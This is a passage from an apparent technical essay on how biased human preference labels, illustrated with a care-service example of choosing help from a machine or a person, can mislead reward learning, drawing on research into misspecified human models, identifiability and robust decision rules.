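Blair, Larson and Law tested a method closer to decision analysis, also in 2025. A language model talked with each participant about examples of an AI agent's behaviour and prompted them to reflect on what they valued. A second model then used the conversation to predict the participant's judgments of new examples. Across studies with 30 participants, its predictions were 9 to 12% more accurate than those of a similar system without the reflection. Accuracy was measured against the participants' own judgments, so the result shows that reflection made people easier to predict, perhaps because it clarified their views or because the conversation influenced them. The objection about facilitators is more serious here, because one language model could lead millions of people through the same questions and push them all in the same direction.

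Kazantzidis and colleagues gave their users some direct experience by letting them drive inside the learned simulator before comparing clips. Two other remedies need little new technology. Developers could use the labelling form to tell people how certain answers will affect the weight of their labels, and they could show people typical successes and failures of the current system, as Dandekar and colleagues suggest.

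Several of the remedies with the best evidence depend on information that doesn't exist for a situation nobody has lived through. Certainty adjustments require data on real choices to set the cut-off, and the best cut-offs for existing goods range from "probably" to almost complete certainty. Cheap talk requires knowing which way people err. Reports from others require someone who has experienced the situation, although people who have lived through part of it, such as those who rely on carers, can still help.

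Decision analysis transfers better because it has people judge parts that are more familiar than the whole. It also separates the woman's values from her predictions. Her weights record how much privacy, company and safety matter to her, while her scores are guesses about what a machine or a stranger would provide. If the first users report that the machine is less safe than she assumed, the system can lower the machine's safety score from 70 without asking her again. At 20, the machine's total would fall to 53, and the stranger would score higher. The system could not make this correction if she had only answered "a machine". Her weights may still change when she begins to need help.

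## What these errors do to a reward learned from the answers

A learning system that receives only the answer "a machine" has to assume something about how often such answers are right. If that assumption is wrong, collecting more answers can make the learned reward worse. The example below uses invented numbers to show how this happens.

### A majority that is wrong

Suppose a care service uses an AI system to learn whether most people who can no longer dress themselves want help from a machine or from a person. The system starts by treating the two possibilities as equally likely, then collects answers from healthy people. Most people in that situation want a person, but 60% of the healthy people misjudge what they would want and answer "a machine".

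The system treats each answer as right with probability 0.8. An answer of "a machine" is then four times as likely if the machine account is true (0.8) as if it is false (0.2), so it multiplies the odds of that account by 4, and an answer of "a person" divides them by 4. Ten answers split six to four for the wrong account, which leaves two net votes and odds of 4², or 16 to 1, in its favor. A hundred answers split in the same proportion leave 20 net votes and odds of 4²⁰, or about 10¹² to 1.

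| What the system assumes about each answer | Odds for the wrong account after 10 answers | After 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| right 80% of the time | 16 to 1 | about 10¹² to 1 |
| right 60% of the time | 2.25 to 1 | about 3,300 to 1 |
| right 60% or 40% of the time, equally likely | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| right 60% or 40% of the time, with 60% nine times as likely | 1.9 to 1 | about 9 to 1 |

Assuming a lower reliability, as in the second row, only delays the mistake. The assumption in the third row avoids it, because a 60–40 split then has two equally good explanations: people want a machine and 60% of them say so, or people want a person and only 40% say so. The odds stay at 1 to 1 however many people answer.

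If only 40% of people had misjudged the case, the same arithmetic would have given odds of 10¹² to 1 in favor of the right account. The assumed reliability would then have affected only how quickly the system became confident.

Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz study the general form of this problem in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (2016), using two possible states of the world and a stream of two-valued signals. If observers are unsure how informative the signals are and which state each signal favours, even an endless stream may not reveal the true state. In the last row of the table, the odds level off at 9 to 1, which is the system's starting assumption about people's reliability. Another system with a different starting assumption could read the same million answers and permanently disagree with it.

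Acemoglu and colleagues point out that an observer who is certain how reliable the answers are has to attribute any surprising result to chance. If answers were right 80% of the time, a split as even as 60 to 40 would turn up in fewer than one in 100,000 surveys of a hundred people. A developer who noticed this would know that the 80% figure was wrong, but still wouldn't know which account to believe.

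A bias can also do damage without misleading a majority. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers errors that depend on raters' state while they work, which raters in the same conditions may share. It predicts that reward models will learn such errors. In its example, the share of people preferring one reply moves from 50% to 53%. In the Bradley-Terry model, that reply then scores only 0.12 points higher than the other. But a system that always picks the higher score would produce the favoured kind of reply every time, although people had been evenly divided. By contrast, the random label flips in Wu's experiment would only shrink a lead, given enough data.

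### Questions that look more informative than they are

Reliability also affects which questions are worth asking. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), a paper on robots that learn from comparisons, measures a question's value as the learner's uncertainty about what the person will answer, minus the person's own uncertainty when answering. If two accounts are equally likely and answers have reliability r, an answer carries 1 − H(r) bits of information, where

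H(r) = −r log₂ r − (1 − r) log₂(1 − r)

Settling a choice between two equally likely options takes one bit of information. An answer that is right 90% of the time provides 0.53 bits, and one that is right 60% of the time provides 0.03. It would take more than 18 of the less reliable answers to provide as much information as one of the more reliable ones.

*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) warns that a learner that chooses questions based only on its own uncertainty will favor those with noisy answers. Subtracting the person's uncertainty corrects this, but only if the learner can identify which questions people find hard. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the care system assumes a reliability of 0.8 for every question and is choosing between two questions.

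| Question | Current odds | Bits expected if reliability is 0.8 | True reliability | Bits really carried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Should the machine knock before it comes in? | 19 to 1 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.12 |
| Would people rather have a machine or a person? | 1 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.6 | 0.03 |

The system will ask the second question, overestimating the information it will get by a factor of nearly ten. The first question would have provided four times as much information as the second. Developers should try to make the unfamiliar question easier to answer before asking it thousands of times. They shouldn't ask only about knocking, because the answers reveal little about what people want when they need help. ReQueST's penalty for unrealistic clips helps a little, but a realistic clip can still show a way of life that nobody has experienced.

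*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2025) shows that a wrong model does damage both when it is used to select the data and when it is used to interpret them. The analysis covers prediction in general, not just preferences. It splits the error of a fitted model into three parts: the gap between the truth and the best version of the model, the gap between that version and the one fitted to limited data, and a term for whether the two gaps point the same way. For example, if the best version is 3 units too high for some case, the squared error is 25 when the data push the fitted model up by another 2 units and 1 when they push it down by 2.

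Tang and colleagues therefore choose cases that are informative, resemble those the model will meet in use, and tend to counteract its bias. In their experiments, this worked better than choosing cases only for how informative they were. To use this method on preferences, a developer would need some idea of which way the model of people is wrong.

### How wrong a model of people can be

Most theory on this subject concerns systems that infer a reward from what people do rather than from the comparisons they make. Both kinds of system need a model of how people's wants lead to their choices, and that model is never exactly right.

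Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, proved one alarming result and one reassuring one. The alarming result is that a model of people can be almost perfect and still lead to a badly wrong reward. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and an unknown quantity θ determines which numbers are rewarding. The person behaves as the learner assumes unless θ is below 0.001, in which case numbers in a narrow band around the observed choice become a billion times more likely. If the band is narrow enough, this hardly changes the person's behaviour overall. But the observed choice is strong evidence that θ is below 0.001, and the learner misses it because its model leaves out this exception.

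Hong and colleagues consider such cases unlikely in practice, because someone has to place the error exactly where the data are. Their reassuring result rules them out with a condition called *strong log-concavity*. Roughly, this means that making an option more rewarding never turns people away from it. The average squared error in the reward is then at most

(2/c) × (average error in the model of people)

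where c measures how sharply choices distinguish one reward from another. Halving the error in the model of people halves this limit.

The condition can fail, for example if someone grows suspicious of a care machine because it sounds too good. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation problem that violates the condition, though the biases they simulated were consistent with the reassuring result. They also recorded ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before reaching the landing pad. A learning algorithm that assumed near-perfect play inferred the wrong target, and the error shrank as the algorithm's model of the players improved.

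Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, are less optimistic. They object that the distance between two sets of reward numbers is a poor measure of harm. If one reward gives the machine 0.01 and the person 0, while another gives them 0 and 0.01, the two are very close but lead to opposite choices. Multiplying every score by 100 produces a distant reward that leads to the same choices. Skalse and Abate instead use a measure that is zero only when two rewards produce the same ranking of all ways of behaving. They work out exactly which errors in the model of people are tolerable, and conclude that very mild errors in that model can lead to very large errors in the reward.

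Their measure is better for a system that will act on the reward. But their results are mathematical, so they show which errors would be harmful but not how often people make them. Hong and colleagues accept that a new environment can magnify a small error in the reward, so even their result offers little reassurance under distribution shift.

A wrong estimate of the overall noise in people's choices can be harmless. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that it leaves the ranking of behaviours intact if choices vary randomly around people's preferences, as the logistic model assumes. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) examines learners that are wrong about which options a person had, a mistake that can reverse the reward. If the 40-year-old woman chose a machine over a stranger, and the system assumed she could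 also have chosen her sister, it would wrongly infer that she prefers the machine to her sister. In the paper's most extreme case, the person's choice is actually the worst of the options the learner assumes were available, and the learner moves strongly towards the opposite of the true reward.

Irrational behaviour can even be informative if its form is known. In simulations for *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that people were noisily rational did far more harm than the irrationality itself. A short-sighted person, for example, may walk to a small reward because a larger one is too many steps away for her to consider. A learner that accounts for this infers nothing about the larger reward, but one that assumes she considered both infers that the larger one can't be worth much more to her.

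### Letting reliability vary

Noise that differs between comparisons does more harm than a wrong estimate of the overall noise level. Suppose option A is worth 2 points more than B to people, and option C is worth 3 points more than B. A is familiar, so people choose it over B 88% of the time, as the logistic formula predicts. C is unfamiliar, and people's answers are only half as sensitive to the difference in value, so they choose it over B 82% of the time. A learner that assumes both sets of answers are equally reliable infers a lead over B of 2 points for A and only 1.5 for C. It therefore wrongly ranks A above C, even though nobody's answers were biased in either direction.

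A learner could avoid this by giving each answer its own reliability. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tested a version of this on questions with a known right answer and a typical biased one. In the best-known question, people read about a politically active woman called Linda, and most judge her more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. The team simulated labellers who chose the biased answer three times as often as the right one. A language model then estimated how likely each chosen answer was to reflect a bias, and the higher the estimate, the less the label counted.

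On the larger of two datasets, the AI system answered 42.4% of test questions correctly before this training. When the team treated every label as equally reliable, training reduced accuracy to about 1.7%, whatever fixed reliability they chose. Accuracy rose to 67.6% when they used a separate reliability for each label.

The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points over ordinary training for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four kinds on which it was close to guessing. Horter and colleagues also gave the judge 20 examples of each bias with known answers, and reversed its verdicts where they tended to be wrong.

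In the care system example, suppose a judge discards 80% of the 60 mistaken answers and 20% of the 40 correct ones. That leaves 12 answers favoring a machine and 32 favoring a person, so the odds become 10¹² to 1 for the right account. If the judge instead discards half of each group at random, 30 and 20 remain, and the odds are still a million to one for the wrong account. Psychologists know why the popular answer about Linda is wrong, but nobody yet knows which answers about the machine are wrong. A judge would therefore have to rely on general signs such as haste or unfamiliarity, which don't distinguish mistaken answers from correct ones well.

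Reliability can also vary between the features of a single option. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) gives the example of someone who, when showing a robot how to carry coffee, consistently keeps the cup away from a laptop but pays little attention to how close it comes to people. Under the paper's method, the robot keeps what it learned about the laptop and discards what it learned about people. It then asks the user to compare options that differ in distance from people, and tells them to concentrate on that distance. In simulation, discarding the poorly taught part improved results by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, both discarding that part and telling users what to concentrate on helped.

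The method needs a list of features that might matter and a way to tell which ones people neglected. Merker and colleagues identify neglected features by how much each one varies across demonstrations. But the method assumes that people judge well once they pay attention, and someone could think hard about how lonely life with a machine would be and still get it wrong.

### Adding a term for the bias

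If errors lean one way, a designer can add the lean to the formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + b)))

Here b is the push towards A from the question or the situation. Some pushes are easy to measure. Suppose people choose reply A 70% of the time when it appears first and 50% when it appears second. Both figures fit a true lead of 0.42 points for A and a push of 0.42 points towards whichever reply comes first. Marklund and Van Roy's method separates goals from beliefs in a similar way, because a person's expectations about the future count only where a clip ends.

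This works because the designer can vary the order while the replies stay the same. But a mistaken idea of life with a machine is present whenever the machine is an option. If 60% of people choose the machine, r(machine) − r(person) + b must equal 0.41. People might slightly prefer the machine and have no bias, or they might prefer a person by half a point and have a bias of 0.91 towards the machine. Collecting more labels would make the estimate of the total more precise but would not separate the preference from the bias.

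Other errors also remain however many labels are collected. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) analyses learners with an inaccurate picture of their environment. Part of the error in the learned reward comes from having too few labels and part comes from the inaccurate picture, so more labels alone reduce only the first part.

### Why labels cannot reveal their own bias

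Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this result. They describe a person by a reward and a *planner*, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any behaviour and any reward, some planner turns that reward into that behaviour. So even if we knew what someone would do in every situation, we couldn't rule out any reward from their behaviour alone.

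Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't resolve this kind of ambiguity. A person who wants a machine and chooses well behaves exactly like someone who wants to avoid machines and always chooses what she least wants. The second description is hardly more complicated, because it only reverses the reward and the planner. Some absurd explanations, such as that she wants nothing and happens to act as she does, are simpler than the true one.

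The proof depends on what counts as simple, and one could invent a language in which the true explanation was the shortest. Nobody seriously thinks that people always choose what they least want, but ruling this out requires an assumption about people that doesn't come from the data. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that developers have to supply such assumptions. For everyday choices, it is safe to assume that people mostly choose what they want. In the care example, the competing assumptions are that people are right 60% or 40% of the time, and neither is absurd.

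Watching people use the machine would not always show how well it works. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer who sees which option a person keeps choosing but not how well each option works. Suppose a machine works well on half of all days, and its user remembers half of the bad days as good ones. She remembers 75% of days as good, so she makes the same choices as an unbiased user whose machine works well on 75% of days. Watching her for longer gives the observer no evidence about which explanation is true.

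Biechy and colleagues also show that an experiment can expose *confirmation bias*, in which people discount evidence against what they already believe. If the observer makes an option fail several times in a row, an unbiased user gives up on it, while a user who is already confident in it discounts the failures and keeps choosing it. The test can miss a bias that doesn't depend on belief. Someone who overlooks some successes but notices every failure would see the forced failures just as an unbiased user does. A developer could run this test on film recommendations, but should not deliberately make a machine fail while it is dressing someone.

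### Checking answers against real outcomes

The observer in that example could have told the two users apart by finding out how often the machine worked. Information from outside the labels also helps the care system. Suppose it can look up 50 earlier cases in which healthy people judged an unfamiliar aid, such as a hoist or a stairlift, and later lived with it. In 30 of them, the first judgment turned out to be wrong. If the system began with reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 equally likely, these cases make 0.4 about 58 times as likely as 0.6. The hundred answers, which were uninformative before, now give odds of about 57 to 1 for the right account.

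This works only if people misjudge hoists and dressing machines in the same way. Testing people's judgment on the wrong cases can do harm. Suppose the system had tested people on familiar questions, such as whether a machine should pinch, and found them right 90% of the time. It would then multiply the odds by 9 for each net vote, and the same hundred answers would give odds of about 10¹⁹ to 1 in favor of the wrong account.

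### Acting on more than one reward

When no check is available, a system can consider several possible rewards and choose actions that do reasonably well under all of them. Suppose the kind of help people want is worth 10, the other kind is worth −10, and letting people switch between the two is worth 7 rather than 10 because it costs more. If the system thinks the two accounts of what people want are equally likely, installing machines is worth 0 on average, so it offers the choice. If it favors the wrong account by 10¹² to 1, it installs machines, and the result for people is worth −10.

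At 9 to 1, machines still have the higher average, 8 against 7. A more cautious rule would compare the worst results and offer the choice, which would score 3 lower than machines if people did want machines. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2025) applies similar caution to choosing questions. The learner cannot know the answer in advance, so it seeks the feedback that would reduce the remaining ambiguity most in the worst case.

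Both rules need a list of rewards that includes the true one, or something close to it. If most people who struggle to dress would rather have clothes they can put on themselves, the system won't learn this with either rule, because it only asked about help from a machine or a person.
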